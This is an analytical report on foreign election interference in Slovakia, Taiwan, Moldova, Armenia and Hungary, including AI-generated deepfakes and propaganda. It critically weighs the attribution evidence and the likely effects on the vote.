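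AFP's Robert Barca counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them on Marček's posts, and another 30,000 on a single Instagram post. Harabin's Telegram post added 13,000. The total was about 143,000 recorded views, in a country with 4.4 million registered voters. Kundra reports the Facebook figure as people, but some people may have watched more than once. The full audience was larger, because the recording also spread on YouTube and TikTok, in closed groups and in chain emails that included a transcript. A search with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that covered public pages and groups, found only about 20 posts that referred to the fake, because most of the spreading was done by personal accounts, which the tool did not track.

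### Evidence of a Russian role

The best evidence for a Russian role is that Russian accusations coincided with the recording in timing and theme. On the day the recording appeared, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia, and named Šimečka. The following evening, Russian state television led with the same accusation and apparently interviewed only Harabin.

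The two reconstructions differ on the order of events. In Kőváry Sólymos's timeline, the SVR statement was public 22 minutes before Harabin shared the video, while Kundra places it two hours afterwards. If the statement came first, the SVR cannot have been reacting to Harabin's post, so either it knew about the recording in advance or the overlap was accidental. If it came later, Russian officials could have been joining in with a story that was already circulating. Neither order proves that they planned the statement and Harabin's post together. The quoted parts of the statement are about American pressure and do not mention a recording.

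A Slovak forger could also have chosen the theme of election fraud without Moscow's help. Several parties, especially Robert Fico's Smer and the far-right Republika, had already campaigned on the danger of a rigged vote, and one survey found that up to 54 per cent of voters feared fraud. The quality of the fake does not suggest that a state made it. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who examined it, could not tell which method its maker had used, and almost anyone could have obtained suitable software.

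Daniel Milo, who headed the interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, worked from the hypothesis that Russia was responsible. "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it," he told Kundra. That argument rests on the style of the operation, and Milo also said his centre could not prove a connection between the recording and the SVR statement. Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and infringement of her rights. It is still not known who made the recording.

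### Whether the recording changed the result

Smer won the election with 22.9 per cent of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with 18 per cent. Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, became prime minister. The Dial introduced Kundra's article by saying that an altered video "swung a recent national election", although Kundra wrote that nobody could definitively measure its influence.

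Much of the speculation began with the exit polls, which had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the polls probably underestimated Fico because his more distrustful supporters would not talk to pollsters. A simpler reason not to blame the recording for the gap is that exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days. Voters it had turned against Progressive Slovakia would have told pollsters they had chosen another party, so the polls would already have included its effect.

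De Nadal and Jančárik argue mainly that Fico's victory can be explained without the deepfake. Pro-Kremlin websites had operated in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Almost four in five saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. The war had raised fears about energy supplies and brought in many refugees, who 69 per cent of Slovaks thought received preferential treatment. A candidate who opposed sanctions on Russia could do well under these conditions.

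This explains well why Fico was popular, but not whether the recording won him additional votes. Public attitudes that had formed over years might have made the fake more persuasive, and De Nadal and Jančárik themselves describe the electorate as fertile ground for it. Those attitudes might also have made it redundant, because people who already believed that liberals were stealing the election were unlikely to be planning to vote for Šimečka. De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that the recording had no effect. They criticise researchers who play down misinformation because its measured audience is small, pointing out that messaging apps hide much of the traffic and that Slovak politicians spread falsehoods themselves.

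The margin is more informative. Smer finished almost 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To account for that lead, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 voters from Šimečka to Fico, which is more than half of all its recorded views, even if every view came from a different voter. If it only persuaded Šimečka's supporters to stay at home, it would have had to persuade 148,000 of them, more than the total number of recorded views. Many of those views also came through Harabin and Marček, whose followers were unlikely to support Progressive Slovakia. The recording could have decided who came first only if its uncounted audience was very large and unusually easy to persuade.

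An effect too small to change which party came first could still have affected whether Fico won a majority. The Slovak National Party, whose seats he needed, cleared the 5 per cent threshold by fewer than 20,000 votes. A story about liberals rigging the count might have brought some nationalist voters to the polls, though there is no evidence that it did.

Estimating the recording's effect on the vote would require data on who heard it, how they had intended to vote and what they did. The best source would have been a panel survey in which researchers interviewed the same voters before 28 September and again after the election. They could have paid special attention to late deciders, since 30 per cent of voters were still undecided a week before the recording appeared. Even then, researchers could not simply compare people who heard the recording with people who did not, because Harabin's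 followers already differed from other Slovaks. They would need similar people to have had different exposure by chance, for example because a platform removed copies at different times. Researchers could also play the recording to randomly chosen volunteers in an experiment, but many Slovaks now know that it is fake. The experiment would also not capture the effect of hearing it from a trusted politician two days before a vote.

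### Spamouflage and the 2024 presidential election

In April 2024, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* attributed much of the AI content around Taiwan's 13 January election to Spamouflage, which the company calls Storm-1376. The report describes little of the technical evidence behind that attribution.

The best-known item was a fake endorsement by Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, who had left the presidential race in November 2023 and backed nobody. On election day, Spamouflage posted audio clips in which a voice like his endorsed one of the remaining candidates. Microsoft considers the voice "likely AI generated" because Gou had made no such statement. The lack of any such statement shows that the endorsement was false, but an impersonator could in principle have recorded it.

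YouTube removed the clips before they reached many people. Taiwanese fact-checkers also had advance warning. Days earlier, they had exposed a fake letter from Gou endorsing the same candidate, and Gou's campaign had announced legal action. By the time the audio appeared, journalists and many voters could already have known that the endorsement was false. Slovak fact-checkers had no such warning and did not publish until late evening.

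Spamouflage also used AI in less deceptive ways. In December it spread a series of AI-generated memes about William Lai (Lai Ching-te), the candidate of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The memes counted down the days until voters could remove the party from power. Spamouflage also posted videos of AI-generated news presenters talking about Taiwanese officials. Its operators made these with CapCut, a video editor owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and had been using such presenters since at least February 2023. Lai won the election. Microsoft described these campaigns under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)", although it did not measure their effect on voters.

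According to Microsoft, this was the first time its analysts had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. That claim covers only elections and only what Microsoft saw, and it leaves out cases like Slovakia, where nobody knows whether a state was involved. It therefore doesn't prove that AI interference began in Taiwan, though commentators have often treated it as proof. The same report describes Spamouflage using AI-generated pictures in August 2023 to spread the claim, in at least 31 languages, that the US government had started the wildfires in Hawaii with a "weather weapon". China-linked accounts had also aimed AI-generated memes at American audiences that summer. Spamouflage was thus already using AI in propaganda about the United States before the final weeks of the Taiwanese campaign.

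Microsoft then predicted that China would create and amplify AI content around the 2024 elections in India, South Korea and the United States, which led to talk of Taiwan as a "dry run". But that prediction does not establish why China used AI content in Taiwan.

### Repetition and distortion

Microsoft could list only the items its analysts found. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 35 fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, officials and others in Taiwan about what they were seeing. The interviews ran from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, and the team did similar work in India later in 2024. Most of the people they spoke to had expected deepfakes to be the main problem but saw relatively few.

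The Taiwanese interviewees worried more about repetition. A language model can reword one message for hundreds of posts, so that it seems to come from many independent people. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta", after copy-and-paste. They also use the term for the many artificial news presenters that appeared on YouTube shortly before the vote. One burst of reworded posts followed a government alert whose English text mistakenly announced a missile when China had launched a satellite. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that real users cannot get through.

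On this account, operators often aimed to decide what people talked about, and their posts did not need to be false to do that. This makes fact-checking a less useful defence. It also makes it harder for operators to measure their results, because no single story has to succeed.

AI also helped with language. Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, and conversion mistakes used to give Chinese operators away. Ethan Tu, the founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, described accounts that argued with Taiwanese users on a local forum while also arguing about American politics in good English. He took this as a sign that they were not ordinary Taiwanese. If he was right, the operators were targeting a small electorate and a large one at the same time, which suggests they were not testing their methods in Taiwan before using them in the United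 States.

In Taiwan, the study's team interviewed only people who track or fight propaganda, not those who make it, so its account of the operators' purposes comes from outsiders. The lead author also works at Microsoft Research, so the study is not entirely independent of Microsoft's own reporting. The study describes one election, held when convincing video was still hard to make.

### The local elections of November 2026

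Fake video was much more common by the time Taiwan elected mayors and county magistrates on 28 November 2026. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), a Newtalk article, summarised an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter that found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP over the previous year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. They had attracted tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half in the four months before the vote.

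Some of the videos made serious false claims, including that President Lai held an American green card and planned to flee if war broke out. The most widely shared deepfake put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action, and Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reported three weeks before the vote that Taiwanese fact-checkers had identified it as fake. Other videos simply mocked politicians, showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform or a former president performing popular dances, and hardly anyone would have mistaken them for real footage. These fit the 2025 study's category of "deep roasts", which ridicule a politician without hiding the use of AI.

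The evidence for a Chinese link varies in strength. Some accounts that spread the videos had ties to a Chinese company called Borderless, which Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of running influence operations. Many claimed to be in Taiwan but gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong, and some used simplified characters that Taiwanese people do not write. The accounts also posted mainly during office hours, which suggests paid staff but does not show where they were, because Taiwan and China share a time zone.

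AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports that the National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items from China in the first nine months of the year, a rise of about 48 per cent. Official figures like these need more care, because the count may include items that nobody read and "disputed" is a broad category.

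The government also disagreed with Meta about accounts it had flagged. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report, says that officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Their names followed 27 patterns, and 74 per cent of a group of 2,400 gave their location as China. One official described accounts that first chatted about subjects such as fortune-telling, then attacked the ruling party and said they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. The official may have been describing other accounts, or the operators may not yet have used the ones Meta removed. The naming patterns show that someone created accounts in bulk, but they are weaker evidence of the accounts' purpose.

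According to the same report, about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them aimed at the DPP. The videos had drawn 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions. Some may be the same ones that the BBC and The Reporter found. After the vote, the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab reported that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads had received more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). These figures suggest that at least part of the campaign reached an audience, even if Meta was right about the accounts on the government's list.

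Researchers at Vanderbilt University, which had released the GoLaxy papers, also reported that AI-generated personas promoted pro-Beijing views before the vote. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) relays their findings from the New York Times.

The DPP, the party under attack, won 10 of the 22 contests, up from 5 in 2022, and took 48.0 per cent of the vote to 46.9 per cent for the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). On election night, The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026) reported that the party was on course for its first island-wide lead in a local election since 2014. Shen lost Taipei by about eight points, but the city is a KMT stronghold that the DPP last won in 1994, and observers had at first thought he had little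 chance, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026).

These results rule out a large nationwide swing against the DPP, but not a smaller loss of votes. The party led in Yunlin county by only 173 votes, with a recount due in December, so even a very weak campaign could matter there. Votes may also be the wrong measure, since disinformation could damage trust in democracy without changing how anyone voted, according to experts interviewed for *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026).

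### Motives in Taiwan and Slovakia

Beijing has a reason to interfere in Taiwan's elections that doesn't depend on elections elsewhere. It claims the island as its territory and refuses to deal with the DPP, which it calls separatist. It has also publicly imposed sanctions on Shen, a Taiwanese politician, and launched an investigation into him. Those measures would not help an operator learn how to use AI in the United States.

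The material was also tailored to Taiwan. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes how someone forgot to delete part of an AI prompt from a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The leftover line was an instruction to write a version in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. The operators removed it within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history.

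In June 2026 a cybersecurity specialist called a set of coordinated Facebook posts linked to China a suspected "test run" for psychological warfare, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026). The posts were supposedly preparation for Taiwan's own election in November, so if the specialist was right, Taiwan was both the test site and the later target.

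Chinese operators seem to have tried to learn about American voters by asking them directly. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* describes fake accounts that posed as Americans and asked their followers what they thought about immigration, drug use and other divisive subjects. Microsoft thought the aim might be to find out which groups of voters held which views before the presidential election. It had only moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran the accounts, and the questions may have been a way of attracting replies. Still, the answers could provide information about American voters that no election in Taiwan could.

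Operators could still reuse what they learn in Taiwan. Spamouflage works in 58 languages and across more than 175 websites, so a method that succeeds in one place would be easy to copy to others. But this reuse would be a by-product of operations that Beijing had reason to run anyway.

No one has identified who made the Slovak recording, so their motive can't be examined. If Russia made it, it had an obvious local reason, since Fico opposed sanctions and wanted to stop arming Ukraine. To show that the recording was also a pilot, investigators would need evidence that someone studied the outcome and used the lessons elsewhere. Kundra notes that a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, appeared about a week later, but he reports no link between the two. He also mentions that Poland's main opposition party used a deepfake of the prime minister in a broadcast before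 the country's October election, so European politicians were making such fakes themselves. If a Slovak made the recording for domestic reasons, the most famous example of the testing-ground claim involved no foreign actor.

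## Moldova, Armenia and the movement of methods between small countries

In Moldova, unlike in Slovakia, investigators have traced much of the interference to named organisations, banks and people. Moldova held a presidential election and a referendum on EU membership in the autumn of 2024, and a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. One of the Russian organisations that had worked there was operating openly in Armenia when that country elected its parliament on 7 June 2026. The two countries provide the clearest record so far of interference methods moving from one electorate to another, though many of those methods had little to do with AI.

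### Moldova's votes of 2024

The largest known operation of 2024 was a payment scheme. *The Russian FIMI Playbook in Moldova*, a policy paper from the Berlin think tank LibMod, reports that Moldovan police documented transfers of about $39 million to some 138,000 people in September and October, an average of about $280 each. (FIMI is the EU's term for foreign information manipulation and interference.) The money went through Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank with links to the defence ministry. *Mapping of Election-Related FIMI Enablers and Incentives in the Republic of Moldova*, by Boțan, Culeac and Panainte, cites an intelligence service figure of some 150,000 accounts that the bank opened for Moldovans that year.

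The referendum on EU membership passed by 749,719 votes to 739,155. It would have failed if about 5,300 Yes voters had voted No, which is less than 4 per cent of the number of people who received money. Nobody knows how many recipients voted as the organisers wanted, or how many would have done so without being paid. But a scheme of this size, which needed bank cards and local recruiters but not AI, could plausibly have decided so close a vote.

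AI is harder to find in accounts of Moldova in 2024. EDMO describes politicians, Telegram channels and fake accounts spreading false stories that year about migrants from Poland and homeless people from France. Its year-by-year review mentions AI techniques only under 2025, as an escalation. Some AI fakes probably circulated earlier, since Operation Overload had been active in Moldova since September 2023. President Maia Sandu won re-election in the 2024 run-off.

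### The part AI played in 2025

*Manipulation tactics, techniques and procedures used by Russia to influence democratic processes* (2025) is the fullest account of the next campaign. CCSCD, the Moldovan government's centre for countering disinformation, published it five days after the parliamentary election.

The most obvious use of AI was to write text for fake news outlets. CCSCD found 258 web addresses, registered in July and August 2025, for sites that posed as Moldovan or Romanian media. The sites published articles in Romanian that AI had reworded from local outlets and Russian media. CCSCD thinks John Mark Dougan of Storm-1516 most likely coordinated them, although gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he was still running such sites by then. Another site, Restmedia, published in English and looked like an investigative journalism site. AI tools generated all of its content, according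 to research by the monitoring group Reset Tech that the Associated Press reported in Newsday. About a quarter of the content concerned Moldova. Restmedia paid "engagement farms" in Africa to share its articles from verified accounts on X.

Deepfakes were fewer, and some reached hardly anyone. In May 2025 the Telegram channel Gagauznews published a deepfake of Angelica Caraman, the head of the election commission. It altered real footage of her explaining why candidates no longer needed an integrity certificate, so that she appeared to say that French funding for a Moldovan party would not count as foreign interference. About 1,600 accounts on X later reposted the story, one every 45 seconds on average, but few people responded.

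Several G7 governments and their partners also monitored the campaign through the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, which tracks foreign threats to democracy. It recorded more than 450 items that it linked with high confidence to known Russian operations. Operation Overload made an AI video in which Western leaders seemed to accuse Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) of organising fraud. Operation Undercut, which the G7 body links to the SDA, made videos with AI voiceovers and images. X removed Operation Undercut's Moldovan accounts on 22 September, and the operation had new ones running within 24 hours, but its videos attracted little attention.

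| Item from the 2025 campaign | Role of AI | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of people apparently destroying opposition ballots | None identified | At least 5 million views for the English version |
| Video about a supposed ban on men leaving the country | None identified; used a forged decree | Over 2.7 million views |
| 100 TikTok accounts found by Expert Forum | AI helps create such profiles and posts, Expert Forum says | 13.9 million views in a month |
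| Almost 500 TikTok accounts found by Promo-LEX | AI-generated content | 1.3 million views in three days |
| Restmedia articles on Moldova | AI-generated | About 2.4 million interactions |
| Caraman deepfake | AI-generated | About 1,600 reposts, few interactions |

The first two rows come from the G7 body, the Restmedia and Caraman figures from CCSCD, and the TikTok figures from Newsday. Moldpres' *Promo-LEX warns about networks of fake accounts manipulating votes on TikTok* (2025) adds that the accounts in the network Promo-LEX identified used AI-generated content. The table doesn't show AI's share of the whole campaign, which neither CCSCD nor the G7 body calculated. Storm-1516 often used video that was probably AI-generated, so AI may have gone unnoticed in the cases in the first two rows. However, the G7 body judged another ballot-burning video "highly likely to be staged", which would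 not have required AI.

On this evidence, AI supplied a large part of the online material, while people still did much of the distribution. Evrazia, a Russian organisation linked to Ilan Shor, ran a programme called Info-Lider that paid participants up to 5,000 lei (about €250) a month to make and post videos. CCSCD found AI-generated images and videos among their posts, which carried identical sets of hashtags supplied by the coordinators. Paid advertising cost little compared with vote-buying. The Moldovan think tank WatchDog estimated that Shor's network and its allies spent €45,000 on 1,505 Facebook and Instagram advertisements between the end of April and the end of July.

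We can learn little about Moldovan voters from the reach figures. CCSCD counted 42 million interactions with 1,347 fake TikTok accounts, but fake accounts can like each other's videos. The ballot video had more views in English than Moldova has registered voters, so most of its audience must have been elsewhere. One English post said that the authorities were preparing for riots and added, "We've seen this playbook before on January 6th", a reference to the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Operators who wanted to reach Americans could do so directly with stories about Moldova.

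They may still have had Moldova in mind. CCSCD argues in a later report, summarised in Moldpres' *CCSCD report*, that Russia spreads hostile stories about Moldova inside the EU to make European leaders less willing to support it. CCSCD thought Restmedia was supposed to plant stories abroad so that Moldovan media would repeat them as foreign news, and that it turned to international readers only after Moldovan officials and journalists exposed it. But three-quarters of Restmedia's content was about subjects other than Moldova, so it may have been an international project from the start.

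PAS kept its majority, and CCSCD judged that the interference had a limited immediate effect on the vote. This assessment is not a measurement, and CCSCD is part of the state that the campaign attacked, so it has reason both to stress the danger and to credit the defence.

### Evrazia's work in Moldova and Armenia

Evrazia offers Russian classes, youth camps and humanitarian aid in countries that Moscow calls its "near abroad". Its trustees include the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, the head of Promsvyazbank and Shor, according to the Union of Informed Citizens, an Armenian group. The United States and the EU sanctioned Evrazia in autumn 2024, and Britain followed in April 2025. Two days before Armenia voted, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Armenian outlet CivilNet published a joint investigation, DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026).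 It concludes that Evrazia's work in Moldova and Armenia was "one operation".

The investigators first describe the aid that Evrazia gave in both countries. In 2024 it sent fuel, fertiliser and grain to Gagauzia and gave cash to 30,000 pensioners. The Moldovan authorities concluded that the payments were meant to buy votes. In August 2025 Evrazia started helping people in Armenia who had been displaced from Nagorno-Karabakh, and it said it had delivered 180 tonnes of food and essentials to 10,000 families. Some of this aid came from the offices of an opposition party, but that party did not stand in the 2026 election.

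The timing also differed. About half of the online posts about Evrazia's work in Moldova clustered around a single aid package in September 2024, the month before the vote. Posts about the Armenian aid first peaked in July and August 2025, ten months before the election. Either Evrazia was building goodwill early or the Armenian aid had less to do with the election. Russia's foreign ministry said the Armenian government blocked another delivery in March 2026 under rules on charity before elections.

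Evrazia also recruited clergy in Moldova. In August and September 2024, the Russian state paid for nearly 900 priests and parishioners to go on "pilgrimages" to Moscow. Moldova's security services say organisers there offered them Russian bank cards and contracts worth $300 to $1,000. To receive the money, priests had to sign cooperation agreements with Evrazia. The organisers apparently expected them to turn their congregations against EU membership.

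DFRLab and CivilNet report no such payments to Armenian priests. In Armenia, Evrazia joined an existing dispute between Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and leaders of the Armenian Apostolic Church. The website armspyurk.com opened at the end of January 2026 with a petition to defend the church. The site also carried a demand for honest elections and a list of "prisoners of conscience" that named four archbishops and Samvel Karapetyan, the billionaire who founded the pro-Russian party Strong Armenia.

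The investigators found that armspyurk.com closely resembled mostenire.online, a site that Moldova had blocked around its 2025 election. Both sites used Russian servers, claimed to be civic initiatives defending the church, and collected signatories' personal data. The Armenian site gave an address in Yerevan, but its privacy policy named a man in Saint Petersburg as responsible for the data. Mika Badalyan, an Armenian member of Evrazia's board, called it "our initiative".

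Evrazia's link to the Moldovan site is weaker. Journalists at RISE Moldova traced mostenire.online to a Russian citizen from occupied Crimea, and the joint investigation does not connect that person to Evrazia. The resemblance suggests someone reused a template, but a different Russian group could have made the original.

The Armenian petition also seems to have been much less popular than it looked. It gained 2,930 signatures in its first month and 224,756 in the next, after Badalyan announced an improved website and help from an unnamed "compatriot". Yet the site had only an estimated 456 visitors in March, 419 in April and 538 in May. (The article dates these figures to 2025, but the site did not exist then.) Evrazia also collected signatures in person. Badalyan claimed there were rallies around Easter at twelve churches in Armenia and in 48 Russian cities, but the investigators could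 document only one signature-collection event in Armenia in that period. The site promised a public list of signatories but never published one.

The last method was transporting voters from Russia. Before Moldova's 2024 elections, organisers flew Moldovan citizens from Russia to hubs such as Istanbul and took them on by bus, in several documented cases for free. In March 2026, Badalyan invited Armenians in Russia to contact him if they wanted to return home to vote, and in May he offered help with buying tickets. Armenia's anti-corruption bureau opened a criminal case, saying he had offered bribes to hundreds of people. CivilNet reporters posing as Armenians in Russia exchanged messages with his team for several weeks and received detailed flight information but no ticket.

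There may have been a much larger plan. 1lurer.am's *Russia wants to send 100,000 Armenians to Armenia to vote against Pashinyan* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that put the cost at $50 million, or $500 a person. Euromaidan Press' *Russia plans to move tens of thousands of Armenians home to vote* says Reuters relied on documents and on Western intelligence and government sources. Evidence of a plan doesn't prove that anyone travelled, and CivilNet's experience is a reason for caution.

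AI hardly appears in any of this. The man named on the petition site as responsible for its data posted apparently AI-generated videos on his private Facebook account. Evrazia had also backed a Telegram chatbot in Moldova that recruited people to spread anti-EU messages for money, but a simple script can do that without AI. The Armenian counterpart the investigators describe was a group of students handing out leaflets in the city of Gyumri.

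### Armenia's election of June 2026

Other Russian operations in Armenia did use AI. On 22 May a video on X imitated a Euronews report and claimed that Pashinyan had an aggressive cancer, had two or three years to live, and had assaulted an assistant. *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* (Sadek, 2026) reports that the video had 223,000 views and that fact-checkers identified it as AI-generated. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, found that Storm-1516 targeted Armenia more often than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026 (cited in Sadek, 2026). Operation Overload targeted only Ukraine and France more often than Armenia. DFRLab later mapped the websites and accounts behind Storm-1516's Armenian stories.

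NewsGuard counted 45 million views of false Russian claims about Armenia between April and November 2025. Many of the viewers were probably not voters in this case either, because the claims appeared in eight languages on 11 platforms. Hasmik Hambardzumyan, who edits the Fact Investigation Platform, said in March that AI-generated photographs, audio and deepfakes were appearing in Armenia for the first time.

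Russia applied its heaviest pressure on Armenian voters openly and without AI. A list by commonspace.eu (2026) shows that it restricted imports of Armenian flowers on 22 May, announced bans on brandy, mineral water, fruit and vegetables on 28 May, and restricted live fish on 2 June. On 29 May, Vladimir Putin invoked "the fate of Ukraine" as he and three other presidents demanded a referendum on whether Armenia should choose the EU or the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. Russia also threatened to end duty-free gas supplies, according to RUSI's *Armenia's Election* (2026).

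Russian consultants also tried to manage the opposition. *Filling the Vacuum Post-USAID* (2026) draws on documents obtained by the Dossier Center, an investigative group. It appeared on the blog of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin, so the source is not neutral, but the documents mostly describe failure. The consultants' main candidate was Karapetyan, whom many Armenians soon saw as the Kremlin's man. Their reserve candidate, former human rights ombudsman Arman Tatoyan, was polling at 7.8 per cent by March against a target of 10. The team designed two information campaigns, "Anyone But Pashinyan" and "Come Out", but carried out neither. The only trace of AI in the published account is a reading list for Tatoyan that a chatbot seems to have written.

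Armenians also used covert methods against each other, so not every anonymous page in the campaign was Russian. CivilNet linked people around the prime minister's office to several anonymous Facebook pages that attacked the opposition, according to newdosh.media's *Armenian parties spent nearly half a million dollars on social media advertising* (2026).

Pashinyan's Civil Contract party won decisively, with 726,819 votes, or 49.75 per cent. Strong Armenia took 23.27 per cent, and turnout was 58.9 per cent, according to Public Radio of Armenia's *Armenia’s Central Election Commission finalizes parliamentary election results*. Even if Moscow had brought in 100,000 extra voters and all had chosen Strong Armenia, Civil Contract would have finished almost 287,000 votes ahead. The party won 64 of 105 seats, six short of the constitutional majority it had campaigned for, according to Wojtasiewicz's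 *Pashinyan’s party wins parliamentary elections* (2026). The two main opposition groups rejected the preliminary results, according to Azatutyun's *Armenia’s Ruling Party Declared Election Winner* (2026).

One explanation for Russia's failure is that Armenian journalists passed on little of its material. Forty-seven per cent of the population gets news from Russian television, but DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) found that the Armenian press largely resisted Russian influence before the vote. Another is that few Armenians wanted closer ties with Russia, only 16 per cent in a poll that the Russian consultants themselves commissioned in the summer of 2025.

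### Hungary in April 2026

Hungary, which has about 8 million voters, held an election on 12 April 2026. Three weeks earlier, *Why Russia's targets in Emerging Europe are talking about the "Moldova playbook"* (Nuttall, 2026) set out the allegations of Russian interference. The investigative outlet VSquare had reported that three specialists linked to Russian military intelligence were working from the embassy in Budapest. They answered to Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who also oversaw the SDA's work. The Hungarian government rejected the accusations, and Moscow denied any involvement.

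If the reports were right, Russia moved people and managers between these countries, which would be a form of transfer. But the security analyst Peter Buda pointed out that Moscow wanted to destabilise a pro-Western government in Moldova, while in Hungary it wanted to keep Viktor Orbán's friendly government in power. A method for buying votes against a government would therefore be of limited use to Moscow in Hungary.

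There is even less evidence about AI. Ferenc Fresz, another Hungarian analyst, said that the operation could include AI-generated content, which bots and local media would spread. This forecast does not show that Russian operators used such content or had first tried it in Moldova. Moscow had sufficient reason to care about the result because Orbán obstructed EU decisions on Ukraine.

### The other Moldova playbook

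"Moldova playbook" can mean Russia's methods or Moldova's response to them. The response combined policing with publicity. From April 2025, police fined people who had sold their votes, but waived the fine for those who cooperated with investigators. A court sentenced the governor of Gagauzia, Evghenia Guțul, to seven years in prison for channelling illegal money into politics. In the last days before the vote, police arrested 74 people over an alleged plan for riots. The authorities also blocked more than 100 fake news sites and excluded parties from the election, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldova two days before the elections* (2025).

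DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova’s 2025 elections* (2025) describes how more than thirty outside organisations helped to spot new campaigns by sharing their monitoring and issuing 22 incident alerts. GMF's *Lessons in Resilience* (2025) credits rapid exposure, open communication with the public and the dismantling of interference networks. Since Moldova introduced all these measures at about the same time, no one can say how much each contributed. Sandu particularly credited the prosecutors, who mainly targeted money and organisers.

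The EU brought part of this response to Armenia. In December 2025 its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that Russian-backed networks there were following a playbook "identical" to the one in Moldova. The Armenian government asked for a rapid response team against hybrid threats, and on 17 March 2026 Kallas announced that the EU would send one. Bulgaria, which was due to vote on 19 April, also activated a European mechanism against disinformation.

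Armenia's measures look similar to Moldova's, but it did not necessarily copy them. The government published voter education videos and arrested people on suspicion of electoral bribery, but the rules it cited against Evrazia's aid date from Armenia's 2016 electoral code. Moldova had also declared Evrazia a threat to national security, while DFRLab and CivilNet noted that it could still operate freely in Armenia.

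Opponents of both governments say that such measures restrict legitimate opposition. Armenia's former president Robert Kocharyan, whose alliance came third in June, predicted that the authorities would follow Moldova's example against their rivals. Russia's foreign ministry described the EU team as part of a "Moldovan scenario". Moscow has an obvious interest in that argument, but observers sympathetic to Moldova's response share some of the concern. LibMod says the government based many website blocks and licence suspensions on emergency powers, with limited transparency and judicial review. Boțan and colleagues find that enforcement is uneven and trust in institutions is low. They also list earlier exclusions, including that of the Patria party before the 2014 election, which led to a case at the European Court of Human Rights.

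International observers found that Armenia's election was well run and offered voters a genuine choice, but they also reported uneven campaign opportunities and numerous criminal proceedings against opposition candidates and activists (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Armenia’s voters were offered a genuine choice*, 2026). Sossi Tatikyan, who directs a policy centre in Yerevan, responded to the charge of democratic backsliding by saying that illiberal forces were imitating democratic methods.

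Both sides could be right, since Russia can pay for a candidate's campaign and a government can exaggerate that fact to get rid of a rival. Prosecuting a named person for specific payments is easier to defend than excluding a whole party just before a vote, because the accused can contest the evidence in court and the party's supporters can still vote for it. LibMod therefore wants Moldova to replace its emergency measures with permanent laws that courts and parliament can review, which matters even more if other countries copy Moldova's approach.

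### Transfer between small countries

Evrazia's work is the best-documented transfer so far, because the organisation used similar methods in both countries and its representatives spoke publicly about it. However, it does not support the claim that small democracies are testing grounds for larger ones, because the methods moved from Moldova to Armenia, which has a slightly smaller electorate.

Other operations targeted larger countries before they reached Moldova. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes at least 215 accounts that supported the Romanian presidential candidates Călin Georgescu and George Simion before turning on Sandu. Romania has about six times as many voters as Moldova. Valeriu Pașa of WatchDog estimated that Operation Overload produced about five times as much content for Moldova's 2025 election as it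 had during the last two American ones. If his estimate is right, the operation targeted the United States first and then made a bigger effort in Moldova, rather than running a small trial there before a larger campaign.

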